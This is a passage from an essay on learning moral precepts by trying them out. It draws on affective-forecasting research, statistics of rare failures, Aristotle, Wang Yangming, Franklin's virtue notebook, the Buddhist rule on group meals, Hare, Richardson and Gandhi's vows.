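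Paul's argument applies best to precepts that people can't try a little at a time. You can try being more honest in one conversation and stop if it goes badly, though you can't take back what you said. It is much harder to try out "stay married until one of you dies" or "give up marriage for the sake of God". Catholic religious orders partly deal with this by making candidates live as novices for at least a year before they take vows. But a year among monks may also change what a novice wants, so he may judge the vows by different preferences from the ones he arrived with.

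### How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting, and for a long time they mostly found that people do it badly. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after something unpleasant, such as rejection by an employer. Their explanation was that people don't take into account the mental habits that help them get over bad news. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe another cause, focalism. Football fans imagining their team winning an important game think only of the game and forget about the deadlines and chores that will occupy them the next day.

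Someone deciding whether to confess something to a friend would probably make both mistakes. She would picture the awful conversation but not an ordinary day two weeks later, and she would forget that she usually gets over things.

Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the error in people's predictions of their feelings came from how researchers had measured it. Many studies asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, then later asked how they felt in general. Someone may be very unhappy about losing an election but fairly cheerful in general. When both questions were about the event, people predicted the strength of their feelings much better. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this, and the argument continued.

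More recent studies still find that people overestimate how strongly they will feel, though not always by much. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022), 96 people predicted how happy they would be if someone accepted their offer in an allocation task. They predicted 6.94 on average and reported 6.34. For a bad outcome, they predicted 6.01 and reported 5.52. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) put people into virtual-reality scenes and also found that they felt less strongly than they had expected.

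In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people every evening for a week to predict their feelings for the next day on scales from 0 to 100. The participants also reported their actual feelings on their phones nine times a day. On average they overestimated their good feelings by about 3 points and their bad feelings by about 6. They could tell only roughly which days would be better than usual. When someone expected a day to be 10 points more pleasant than usual for her, it was about 3 points more pleasant.

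In a second study, 69 people named each morning the event they were least looking forward to. On a five-point scale, they expected it to be 0.16 worse than it was and underestimated how good they would feel by 0.15. They overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as bad feelings in general, but predicted sadness and disgust accurately. In about a quarter of the evening surveys, people said the event had not gone at all as expected, so some of the error must have come from mispredicting the event rather than their reactions to it. Few of these events can have been as unfamiliar as making a first confession or having a first child.

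Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, used the older studies to test Paul's argument. They reasoned that if nobody can imagine a wholly new kind of experience, people should forecast their happiness less accurately for events like a serious illness than for events like a football game. They sorted the studies in Linda Levine's meta-analysis into these two groups and found nearly the same error in both, with medium effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.70. They concluded that if their measure is sound, Paul's main argument is mistaken.

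That is too strong, because only four of the 48 studies were about transformative experiences. A rating of overall happiness is also a crude measure of what it is like to be a parent. Someone might correctly predict a 6 out of 7 and still be astonished by what their life is like. But the result counts against treating new experiences as a special case. If people's forecasts are moderately wrong about familiar events too, they can learn about their reactions to both familiar and new experiences by trying them.

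Dunn, Aknin and Norton tested something closer to a precept in 2008. They gave people 5 or 20 dollars and told them to spend it that day either on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference. When the researchers described the experiment to other people, 63 percent expected to be happier spending the money on themselves. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, a replication from 2022, supports the main finding.

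### Predicted and actual conduct

People also mispredict what they will do. Rimma Teper and colleagues (2011) gave students a maths test on a computer and told them that a fault in the program would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar. Other students only read about the situation and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others had predicted. They also showed more physical signs of emotion, and the researchers thought this emotion had held them back.

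Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) asked people whether they would let someone else receive painful electric shocks in exchange for money, and 64 percent said they never would. When other participants faced the choice with real money and a real person to shock, 96 percent took some of the money. In a study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), 83 percent of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil for charity, but 43 percent did.

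Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) told students that a machine was about to give a painful shock to five mice unless they pressed a button, which would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage. No mouse received a shock. Of the students who faced the cages, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only imagined the situation said they would. The students' answers to the usual stories about runaway trolleys did not predict who would press it. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene (2019) replied that such stories are more useful for studying how people think than for predicting what they will do.

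So people sometimes behave better than they expect and sometimes worse, and it is not yet clear when to expect which. Perhaps cheating feels worse when people are about to do it, while money is more tempting when it is actually on offer. Either would be hard to imagine when answering a questionnaire. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that hypothetical answers came closer to real choices when people got more detail about the situation, so some of the error may come from how little the questionnaires describe.

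People can learn from what they do in such cases how much weight they give to a precept, but not how much they should give it. Someone who took money for shocking a stranger has probably learned that he is easier to tempt than he thought and that he should avoid certain situations. He has not learned that it is acceptable to hurt people for 20 pounds. He may learn more about the precept from his reaction afterwards than from his choice. Feeling sick about it is some evidence that he should have given the precept more weight, while feeling fine might mean that the shocks were trivial or that he has started to get used to giving them.

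### When trial changes the judge

People can get used to hardship, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from reactions. A wife who has given in to a bullying husband for twenty years may sincerely say that a good wife keeps the peace and that she is content. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 percent of the widows said so, though widows in India were generally worse off. The widows seem to have grown used to expecting very little.

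Someone who approves of a way of life after years of living it may have learned that it is good, or those years may have trained her to approve of it. The two can feel the same to her. Aristotle thought that people become honest by acting honestly until they enjoy it, and an outsider might describe the same process as wearing down their resistance.

Mill noticed a version of the problem. He thought the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, but he knew many of them choose the lower one. He explained that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily from lack of nourishment. Clark defends this by comparing judges of pleasure to painters, who can see differences between two whites that other people miss. On this view, experience is practice that can sharpen or spoil a person's judgment.

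The explanation may be true, but if we assume that everyone who prefers the pub to poetry has a damaged capacity for poetry, no one's experience can count against poetry. We need some sign of damage other than the preference itself.

One reply to the worry that living by a precept shapes our reactions to it is that people who refuse to try it aren't neutral judges either. Someone who decides what marriage requires without having been married still has tastes she got from her parents, schools and friends. People also don't adapt to just anything. Mill's father spent years training him to love the public good, and the training failed when Mill was twenty. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who adapt completely have no such crisis to report, so we are less likely to hear about them.

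The wife can also check her reactions. Before she marries, she could write down what she would consider unacceptable, then read it again after five years. If she has changed her mind and can't think of a good reason, that is a bad sign. She could spend a month at her sister's and notice whether she dreads going home. She could also ask herself whether she would want her daughter to have the same marriage, since many people who have become used to something still don't want it for their children.

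Some evidence does not depend on her feelings. A doctor can see bruises, and anyone can see whether she has money of her own and is free to leave. People who have left similar marriages are also useful witnesses, because they know what it was like to be content in one, though they have their own reasons to be bitter.

Not all of these checks work equally well for every precept. A month of lying might harm a person's ability to judge lies, though a month without lying will not. Also, some approval that comes only with practice is sound. A man who has trouble admitting mistakes may hate doing it the first ten times and find it a relief after a year. If he can explain what he likes about it, his wife agrees that he is easier to live with, and he could go back to his old ways but doesn't want to, then he has most likely learned something and not just got used to it.

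## Why one trial is not enough

If the man who hated admitting his mistakes had stopped after three attempts, he would have concluded that the precept did not suit him. A first trial can also go well by luck. The cases that would expose a precept's faults may be rare, and a beginner may follow it badly. A precept that worked for someone at thirty may also not work at sixty.

### How many occasions it takes

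Suppose a woman decides to say what she really thinks whenever a friend asks for advice, and this goes badly one time in a hundred. If a precept fails on a share *p* of occasions, the chance of getting through *n* occasions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.01, thirty conversations give her about a 26 percent chance of seeing the precept fail. She needs 299 to reach 95 percent, which would take nearly six years at one conversation a week. If the precept failed one time in five, she would have an 89 percent chance of seeing it fail within ten conversations.

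In practice she doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from her record. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive an upper limit for the rate of harm. After *n* patients without harm, the limit at the 95 percent level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true rate were higher, the chance of treating all *n* patients without harm would be less than 5 percent.

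After one conversation in which honest advice goes well, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. After thirty such conversations the limit is about 9.5 percent, so honest advice might still go wrong nearly one time in ten. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend a shortcut for more than thirty cases, dividing three by the number of cases. They wanted surgeons to remember it when they had not yet had a disaster with some operation. A surgeon who has done sixty operations without a disaster may still be running a risk of one in twenty.

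These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same and that the occasions are independent, so that one good conversation doesn't make the next more likely to go well. Neither assumption holds in most lives. Suppose the trouble depends entirely on the friend, and one friend in a hundred can't bear candid advice. One conversation with each of thirty friends would still give the woman a 26 percent chance of running into the problem, but thirty conversations with one friend would give her a 1 percent chance. Most people have their honest conversations with the same few people, often about the same few subjects. They also pick their moments, so a long run of successes may come mostly from easy occasions.

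The woman must also notice the failures. When a study reports no harm, the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. A friend who resents some advice may say nothing and call less often. If the woman notices only half her failures, her chance of catching at least one failure over thirty conversations falls from 26 percent to 14 percent.

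On the other hand, she rarely starts from nothing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people who estimate the risk of something that hasn't happened yet should take into account what they already knew. If her mother gave honest advice on a hundred similar occasions without trouble, and the woman counts them all, the upper limit falls from 9.5 percent to 2.3. That is too low, because her mother had different friends and may have missed some failures. But such experience is a good reason to trust an old and widely tested precept after fewer trials of one's own than a new one would need.

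### Giving up after a bad start

A single failure can mislead as badly as a single success. People who avoid honesty out of fear never find out that they were too pessimistic, and people who give up after one bad attempt don't find out either. If honest advice goes well seven times in ten, and everyone whose first attempt goes badly gives up, three people in ten will go on believing that it doesn't work.

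Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, showed that this bias arises whenever people repeat what has succeeded and avoid what has failed. It is known as the hot stove effect, after a cat that once sat on a hot stove and "would never jump even on a cold stove" (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, later found that the bias appears even if the learner only tries the thing less often instead of giving it up completely.

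Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when people adapt more slowly. Someone trying a new precept might therefore decide beforehand to try it ten times before judging it. This is sensible only if a failure does little harm. After the shipping clerk she had sent to the canal died, Addams had good reason to change her mind without further trials.

### Trials by a beginner

Suppose a young doctor believes she should tell patients the truth. The first time she has to tell a woman that her cancer has spread, she stands at the foot of the bed, uses two words the woman doesn't know, and leaves after four minutes. The woman is distraught. The doctor might conclude that some patients are better off not knowing, but she has only learned how a patient reacts when the truth is told badly.

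Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, thought that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts. They become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. This raises a puzzle, since someone who does just acts would seem to be just already. Aristotle answered that a person can do a just act without being just, as someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because somebody told him what to write. To act justly in the full sense, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and do it from a settled character. The doctor's first honest conversation may be correct only by chance or because somebody told the doctor what to say.

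Aristotle thought that the right amount of something depends on the person. If ten pounds of food is too much and two is too little, a trainer will not prescribe six pounds for everybody, because six may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Similarly, an experienced doctor may be able to discuss a patient's chances in the first conversation, while a young doctor would do better to stop after the diagnosis and come back with a colleague.

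After two hundred such conversations, the doctor gets different results from the same precept. She sits down, asks what the patient already knows, and stops when the patient stops listening. At first she was too busy choosing her words to notice much else, but now she sees a husband shaking his head behind his wife. When a patient asks whether she should buy a dress for her daughter's wedding in June, the doctor understands that the patient is asking whether she will be alive in June. An honest answer has to address that question, which a beginner might have missed.

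At first the doctor lacked the familiarity with particular cases that Aristotle thought practical wisdom requires. In his example, a man who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thought the young have the same trouble with physics, because its principles come from experience and they can repeat them without being convinced. A medical student who says that doctors should be honest may be in the same position.

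### Wang Yangming on knowing and acting

Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Chinese philosopher, official and general, denied that such a student knows the principle at all. His pupil Xu Ai had objected that everybody knows they should be good to their parents, yet many are not. Wang answered that "if one knows but does not act, one simply does not yet know" (translated in Lederman, 2022, *What Is the “Unity” in the “Unity of Knowledge and Action”?*). He compared these people to a man with a blocked nose who sees something foul in front of him and doesn't mind it. He thought people know pain, cold and hunger only by having felt them. The earlier philosopher Cheng Yi had made a similar point about tigers. Everyone knows they are dangerous, but a man who has been mauled by one looks different when he hears that a tiger is nearby.

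These examples are better evidence that one trial is needed than that many are, since a single mauling is enough. They also fall short of what Wang wanted to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* objects that they show at most that a person must have felt something at some point to know what it is. Someone who was hungry last year can understand hunger without wanting to eat now. By the same reasoning, a student may know that plagiarism is wrong and still plagiarise.

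In letters translated in Fordham University's *from The Philosophy, c. 1525 CE*, Wang points out that nobody learns archery without drawing a bow, or writing without picking up a pen, and he says the same about learning to be a good son. His word for moral training was *gong fu*. Lederman explains that this is more like the physical training athletes still need at their best than a course that ends when the trainee qualifies.

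Wang, however, believed that everyone is born with moral knowledge, which selfish desires obscure. He did not think people learn what a good son does by watching the results. When he was young, he and a friend tried to find the principle underlying things by concentrating on some bamboos, but the friend fell ill on the third day and Wang on the seventh. He later decided that such principles were in the mind, and asked whether the principle of caring for one's parents would disappear when they died. Wang may be right about the principle, but the daughter who did her widowed father's shopping was not being selfish, and she still needed to find out about the three people he talked to at the shop.

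### Blaming the beginner

If lack of skill may explain early failures, a defender of any precept can use it to explain every failure. When a couple are miserable after two years of telling each other every critical thought, an enthusiast can say they haven't learned to do it properly. Their experience can't count against the precept unless he says in advance how much practice is enough. Another test is whether people with ten years of practice get better results than people with one. Many experienced doctors are good at giving bad news, for example, so it is reasonable to blame the young doctor's failed first attempt on her inexperience.

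Skill can also make a bad precept look good. A man who tells people whatever they want to hear will probably be clumsy at first, and some of them will catch him. After twenty years he may be so good at it that he hardly ever sees it fail.

### Franklin's thirteen virtues

Aristotle said that questions of conduct are no more fixed than questions of health, and that people must consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. So someone who has tested a precept thoroughly may need to test it again when her life changes. Benjamin Franklin tried to live by the same short precepts for many years and reached different conclusions about one of them at different ages.

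In the autobiography excerpts published as *Benjamin Franklin (1706-1790)*, Franklin explains that as a young man he set out to become morally perfect. He knew, or thought he knew, right from wrong, and saw no reason why he couldn't always do one and avoid the other. He soon found that he fell back on habit whenever he wasn't paying attention. So he listed the virtues he thought necessary and gave each a short precept. For silence, it was to say only what might benefit others or himself, and to avoid trifling conversation. He believed these precepts fully expressed what he meant by the virtues, so he planned to acquire habits, not to find out what the virtues required.

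Benjamin Franklin gave each of thirteen virtues a page in a notebook. Each page had a column for every day of the week and a line for each virtue. Every evening he put a black spot on the line of any virtue he had violated that day. In the first week he concentrated on Temperance and made no special effort with the others. If he kept that line clear, he tried to keep both Temperance and Silence clear in the second week, and so on down the list. A full course took thirteen weeks, so he could complete four in a year. He compared this to weeding a garden one bed at a time.

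Benjamin Franklin was surprised to find that he had many more faults than he had imagined, but he had the satisfaction of seeing them diminish. He scraped out the marks he had made for old faults so often that his notebook became full of holes, and he switched to ivory leaves that he could wipe with a wet sponge. Later he did one course of self-examination a year, then one in several years, and finally none, though he always carried the little book with him.

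Order gave him the most trouble. It required him to keep his things in their places and to give each part of his business its own time. He decided that a journeyman printer, who worked for somebody else, might manage a fixed timetable, but that a master could not follow one exactly, because he had to see people on business when they chose to come. He was also bad at keeping his papers in place, but his memory was so good that the disorder didn't inconvenience him much. When he wrote about it at seventy-eight, his memory had got worse and he felt the lack of order keenly. The precept stayed the same, but his job affected how far he could follow it, and what he lost by ignoring it depended on his memory.

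Some of this may be an excuse, as Franklin knew. He tells of a man who bought an ax and wanted its whole surface as bright as the edge. The smith agreed to grind it if the man turned the wheel, but the man soon tired and decided to take the ax as it was, saying "I think I like a speckled ax best." Franklin had caught himself thinking the same way, telling himself that so much exactness was a kind of foppery and that people would hate a perfect man. His explanation about visitors is better, because it identifies something specific that masters cannot control. But it explains only the trouble with his timetable, since customers who came at odd hours did not stop him from putting his papers away.

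Franklin concluded that he had fallen far short of perfection but was a better and happier man for trying, much as people improve their handwriting by copying engraved models they can't match. He credited Temperance with his good health, Industry and Frugality with his fortune, and Sincerity and Justice with his country's confidence in him. He may be right, but many temperate people die young, and he had no way to compare his life with the one he would have led without the notebook.

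A larger problem with the notebook was that Franklin's black spots recorded his failures to follow a precept, but not any fault in the precept. If he kept quiet all evening to avoid trifling conversation, and a lonely guest went home feeling unwelcome, the line for Silence stayed clean. A clean line might also mean only that nothing had tempted him that day.

Franklin also could not mark a fault that was not on his list, which at first had twelve virtues. A Quaker friend told him that people generally thought him proud, and convinced him by describing several times he had been overbearing in discussion. Franklin then added Humility, with the precept "Imitate Jesus and Socrates." In practice this came to mean that he stopped contradicting people directly and gave up words like "certainly" and "undoubtedly". He soon found that conversations went more pleasantly and people accepted his opinions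 more readily. He admitted that he had gained the appearance of humility more than the reality, and said that if he ever overcame his pride he would probably be proud of his humility. He could learn from his listeners' reactions that his new manner worked, but not whether he was humble.

### Practice that teaches

However, repetition may only entrench a habit. Aristotle pointed out that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why people need teachers. He also said that someone immature in character is no better off than someone young in years, so a long life is not enough. Franklin found after fifty years that his modest way of speaking came easily, but a habit of interrupting people would also have become easy in that time. People get used to bad ways of living as well as good ones, so the ease of following a precept is little evidence that they understand it.

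Repetition is more likely to teach someone who has a friend like Franklin's Quaker, who sees what she does and will tell her when it goes wrong. Varied occasions also help, because two hundred similar conversations test little more than one does. She must also be ready to change what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wang adjusted his advice to this problem, since he thought that people who act on impulse need to hear about knowing, while people who only speculate need to hear about acting.

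Repetition teaches very little when the results take decades to appear, as they may for the couple who hid their son's adoption.

When results come sooner, a person can check whether she is learning by forecasting them first, as in Dewey's cycle. Before each conversation, the doctor could write down how she expects the patient to take the news and what he will want to know. If her guesses are much better after two hundred patients than after twenty, she has learned something about what honesty requires of her. If they are no better and the conversations only upset her less, she has probably just got used to giving bad news.

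## How exceptions and refinements are found

However good the doctor's forecasts become, she will sometimes not want to tell a patient the truth in the usual way, perhaps because his daughter is getting married that afternoon. If she waits until the next day to tell him, she may have found a case her precept doesn't allow for, or she may have lost her nerve, and an onlooker couldn't tell which.

### Four ways to depart from a precept

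The sister who lied about Saturday to keep the party a surprise relied on an exception to the rule against lying. Once the party begins, she doesn't apologise for the lie, and it would be odd if she did.

The man who stopped bringing home rumours about job cuts had made a refinement, a more exact statement of what the precept requires. When he keeps a stray rumour from his wife now, he thinks he is being honest, not slightly dishonest for a good reason.

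Suppose the two sons tell their dying father that they have made up their quarrel, though they haven't. They may believe that kindness outweighed honesty and also that they owed him the truth. Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that for W. D. Ross, a duty that loses to a weightier one still counts against the act. That would explain why the sons feel uneasy after the funeral, and why one of them might ring the other and try to make the lie true.

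A man who says he is working late and goes to a casino has broken the precept of honesty. He already knew what honesty required, so he learns nothing about it from the lie, though he may learn something about himself.

Philosophers disagree about how to classify some cases. On Furlan's account, Ross allowed exceptions to a principle only where it conflicts with another one, so he would probably say that the sister had a duty not to lie but the good of the party outweighed it. If so, she should have deceived her sister as little as possible, perhaps by saying she was busy instead of inventing a trip to the dentist. Hardly anyone would blame her for the dentist story, which suggests that the party is a real exception.

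People who say that one duty outweighed another can seem to be judging arbitrarily. Beauchamp replies in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that a judgment is not arbitrary as long as the person stays within what the principles demand, even when one principle overrides another. Unlike the man at the casino, who has no principle to support him, the sons could appeal to kindness.

### The rule against group meals

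The oldest detailed account of a rule gaining its exceptions may be in the Buddhist monastic code, which in the Theravada tradition has 227 rules for monks. In one of its stories, Sāriputta, a leading disciple, asks the Buddha to lay down rules so that the order will last. The Buddha replies that he will make no rules until the troubles they address have appeared. In *Buddhist Law According to the Theravada-Vinaya*, von Hinüber (1995) concludes that the rules come from experience, each responding to something a particular person did wrong.

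The rule against group meals is number 32 in a class of offences called *pācittiya*, which a monk has to confess. In the translation in Dhamma.gift's *Bhikkhu Vibhaṅga*, the trouble begins with Devadatta, a monk who had lost much of his support. He and his followers kept asking families to invite them to meals, and people complained. The Buddha then ruled that a monk who eats in a group commits an offence. A group means four monks who accept an invitation and eat cooked food together. Seven more episodes follow:

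1. People invited some sick monks to a meal.
2. In the season for giving robes, people prepared a meal and planned to give the monks cloth afterwards.
3. People invited monks who were busy making robes.
4. Monks who were travelling asked their companions to wait while they begged for food, and the companions told them to eat where they were.
5. The same thing happened on a boat.
6. Monks from many regions came to see the Buddha, and people who saw them arrive invited them to eat.
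7. An ascetic from another order, who was related to the king, wanted to feed the monastics of every religion.

Each time, the monks declined the group meal because they knew the rule and were afraid of doing wrong, and when the Buddha heard about it, he added the occasion to the rule as an exception. The final version forbids group meals except when a monk is sick, making robes, travelling or on a boat, during the robe-giving season, on big occasions, and when another monastic gives the meal.

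In this story the monks find the exceptions by keeping the rule. They obeyed it even where it seemed pointless and reported what happened. In the robe-giving season, for example, they ended up with very little cloth. They were also unwilling to interpret the rule themselves. When they boarded the boat, they already had permission to eat together while travelling, but they didn't assume, as most people would have, that this covered boats.

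This method makes it hard for a monk to invent an exception that suits him, but it depends on having a lawgiver to ask. Von Hinüber reports that the order decided quite early to stop changing the text. Monks have kept reciting one rule, about a simple kind of monastery building, for perhaps two thousand years after it became obsolete.

The seven invitations may never have happened. Von Hinüber thinks the stories about the rules are much later inventions, since some badly misunderstand the rules they are supposed to explain. Wynne (2020), in *When the Little Buddhas are no more*, argues that the tale of the Buddha's refusal and the stories about particular rules belong together, and that monks composed them around the time of a council in the fourth century BC to present an existing list of rules as the Buddha's own. Anālayo, in *The Case of Sudinna*, a study of the story behind the first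 rule, says that such stories were teaching material, not a record of precedents like modern case law.

The seven exceptions are part of the rule that monks recite, however, so somebody thought they were needed. Monks who had lived under the rule without them are the most likely to have noticed the need, though one committee could have written all seven at once. The stories are better evidence of how the monks who told them thought a rule should develop than of how the exceptions arose.

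The rule against theft, by contrast, became stricter. Some monks claimed that it applied only in inhabited places, so the Buddha restated it to cover uninhabited ones too. According to an ancient commentary described by von Hinüber, later additions make a rule stricter when everybody ought to avoid the act, as with theft or murder, and loosen it when the act is wrong only because a rule forbids it to monks, as with group meals. If that is right, the seven exceptions are a poor guide to how "be honest" will develop. Someone who lives by it may mostly find that it covers more than he had supposed, as the man with the biopsy did when he learned that saying nothing could mislead his wife.

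### Hare on learning to drive

Most people have no teacher like the Buddha to rule on exceptions, so they must make their own. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare compared this to learning to drive. A sergeant can teach a recruit almost everything about fixing a bayonet on parade, because one parade is much like another, but an instructor can only begin to teach driving, because road conditions vary so much. Hare concluded that the principles people learn first are provisional, and that people improve them by using them.

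A learner driver hears that he must always pull in to the side of the road when he stops. Later he hears that this is wrong when he is waiting to turn across traffic, and then that he needn't stop at all if the junction is clear. He has also learned to signal before he slows down, but when a child leaps in front of the car, he keeps both hands on the wheel and doesn't signal. From then on he accepts that in an emergency it is better to steer than to signal.

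Hare called this split-second choice a decision of principle. The driver decided that cases like this one should be exceptions, which changed the principle for all of them. "We are always setting precedents for ourselves," Hare wrote. Each person is therefore something like the judge in Brandom's account of the common law.

Hare also thought that a learner driver cannot start from the purpose of the rules. An instructor could tell him to avoid causing needless inconvenience, but he won't know which situations count as that until he has driven. The same is probably true of "don't hurt people needlessly". A boy of fifteen may agree with it completely and not realise that correcting his grandfather's stories in front of guests breaks it.

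It is fairly clear when a driver has improved his principles, because everyone agrees that it is bad to hit a child. Improvement is harder to recognize with honesty. In Hare's general account, a person learns what would follow from each version of a principle and adopts the one whose effects he chooses to pursue. The husband who never mentioned his gambling debts has done that. Hare's safeguard was that deciding what one ought to do means deciding what anyone in such circumstances ought to do, but the husband may be willing to let every husband keep quiet about his debts.

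Hare worried about people who never make such decisions. He described a generation that follows its inherited principles so smoothly that it loses the ability to make decisions. Its children grow up in changed conditions, perhaps after a long war, and find that some of the principles no longer work, but nobody has taught them how to tell which ones to keep. Hare thought people who cling to all the old principles are usually better off than those left with none. He thought the best upbringing gives a child a solid set of principles and plenty of chances to make decisions with them.

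In a later book, *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare put more weight on keeping principles simple. Parents can't teach a principle with forty exceptions, and nobody can use one in a hurry. He recommended fairly simple principles for daily life, and careful thought about unusual cases when there is time. So a person who finds a real exception may do better to remember it than to add it to the precept. For example, a mother teaching her four-year-old not to lie can leave out the exception for surprise parties for now.

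### Richardson's specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson described a way to improve a precept without making exceptions to it, in a 1990 paper called *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. He called it specification. As Furlan sets it out, a new norm specifies an old one if it meets three conditions:

1. If both norms held without exception, any act that satisfied the new one would also satisfy the old one.
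2. The new norm adds a clause of substance, for example about when, how, by whom or to whom to do something, and does not just create an exception.
3. The clause is relevant to the old norm.

"Be honest with your wife by telling her about any worry that may affect her" seems to meet Richardson's conditions. It says how to be honest, and a man who follows it is being honest with his wife. "Do not lie, except to arrange a pleasant surprise" fails the first condition, because the sister's lie satisfies this precept but violates "do not lie". Richardson's method therefore yields refinements but never exceptions.

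Specification became popular in medical ethics, where doctors work with broad principles such as respecting patients' autonomy and doing them good. Furlan's example of a specification is that doctors should respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their written instructions after they become incompetent. The two principles conflict when a patient refuses a treatment that would help him. Doctors can then make both more precise by asking how competent he is and how large and certain the benefit would be. Richardson thought that once people have specified their norms well enough, they will often see what to do just by looking at them.

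Furlan objects that a principle can be specified in many ways, and that choosing between them seems to require a view about which principle matters more. The sons at their father's bedside could specify kindness as "comfort him", which permits the lie, or as "comfort him without deceiving him", which doesn't. Richardson's conditions allow both, so the sons would have to decide how much honesty matters here before they could choose the specification that was supposed to settle that question.

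This is a serious objection to using specification to settle a single hard case in advance, but it is less serious if people can try out their specifications. The sons get only one attempt, whereas the man with the biopsy, who also had several specifications to choose from, picked one, found that his wife slept badly, and picked another.

Richardson's later work accommodates this better. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes a partly pragmatist view on which particular people work out a moral question between them, and the whole moral community may eventually ratify the result. The couple who settled what to do about letters from old boyfriends worked out such a question between them, though the whole moral community is unlikely to ratify their answer.

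### Telling a refinement from an excuse

Any excuse can take the form of an exception or a refinement. A man who wants to hide his gambling from his wife may say that honesty between spouses concerns only things that affect them both. Gandhi was unusually frank about a case of this kind in his *Autobiography*.

Before Gandhi left India to study in London, he promised his mother not to eat meat. He found that English vegetarians defined meat in three ways, and two of the definitions would have let him eat eggs. He decided that his mother's definition was binding, since he had made the promise to her, and he stopped eating eggs.

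In 1912 Gandhi gave up milk. He had read about how cruelly dairymen in Calcutta treated cows and buffaloes, and he also believed that milk was not a natural food for humans. Some six years later, not long before the 1919 campaign, he nearly died of dysentery. A doctor told him he could not rebuild his strength without milk, and Gandhi explained his vow. His wife, Kasturba, said he could surely have no objection to goat's milk. He gave in because he wanted to live and return to his political work.

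Gandhi admitted that he had been thinking only of cows and buffaloes when he vowed to give up milk. But he thought the vow naturally covered the milk of all animals, and that he had kept its letter but violated its spirit. When he wrote this years later, he was still drinking goat's milk and was still ashamed of it. He was troubled less by any harm to goats than by having broken his word.

Three tests for excuses recur in the works discussed so far, and Gandhi's case shows how they work. The first, which Kant and Hare both required, is whether you would allow other people the same exception. Gandhi does rather badly on it. When his ten-year-old son Manilal had typhoid, a doctor recommended eggs and chicken broth, and Gandhi refused on the boy's behalf because he believed there are things one may not do even to stay alive. Chicken broth is arguably worse for a vegetarian than the goat's milk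 he allowed himself, but he had not let his son's danger settle the matter.

This test is easy to pass if you choose the group carefully. The man with the gambling debts might be happy for all husbands to hide their debts, so a better question for him is whether his wife may hide hers.

The second test is whether you stated the exception before you were tempted. The monks in the code got permission before they ate, whereas Gandhi had never mentioned goats until he needed goat's milk. But Hare's driver couldn't have asked anybody about the child in the road, and experience would teach people little if they could only use exceptions they had already thought of. An exception that occurs to you at a convenient moment deserves suspicion, and you can check it later by asking whether you still believe in it when you have nothing to gain.

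The third test is whether the exception serves the precept's purpose. Fuller thought the truck on its pedestal in Hart's park might do so. *The Food Chapter*, part of a modern guide to the code, traces the monks' rule to Devadatta's attempt to split the order, and cites a commentary in which he feeds his followers to keep the group together. Sharing a meal with fellow passengers on a boat does not split the order. Gandhi's vow had at least two purposes, and the exception for goat's milk served only one. It avoided the cruelty to cows he had read about, but goat's milk was no more natural a food than cow's milk.

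The promise to his mother suggests another test, asking what the person you owe something to would say. This is probably the best test for honesty between two people. A man can't ask his wife whether he may hide a particular debt without revealing it, but he can ask her in general, preferably before he has any debts, what she would want to know.

One could defend Gandhi by saying that his vow still bound him but that his life and work outweighed it. His lasting remorse fits this view, but he did not accept it and called what he had done a breach of his pledge. His wife had already offered him a more comfortable account, which is some reason to trust his own.

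### Evidence on excuses

Psychologists have found that people easily persuade themselves that they are being fair. Daniel Batson and his colleagues (1997) let students assign the better of two tasks to themselves or another participant, and gave them a coin to toss if they wanted to. About half tossed it, and around nine in ten of those still gave themselves the better task, a result that fair tosses would hardly ever produce.

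In experiments by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2007), people who had given themselves the easier of two tasks rated this as fairer than other people did when they watched a stranger do the same thing. The following year, the researchers asked some participants to make their ratings while keeping a string of digits in mind, and these participants judged themselves as severely as they judged strangers. Excusing oneself seems to take some mental effort. This is a problem for the idea that careful reflection improves a precept, since someone excusing himself, like the man at the casino, may be reflecting carefully.

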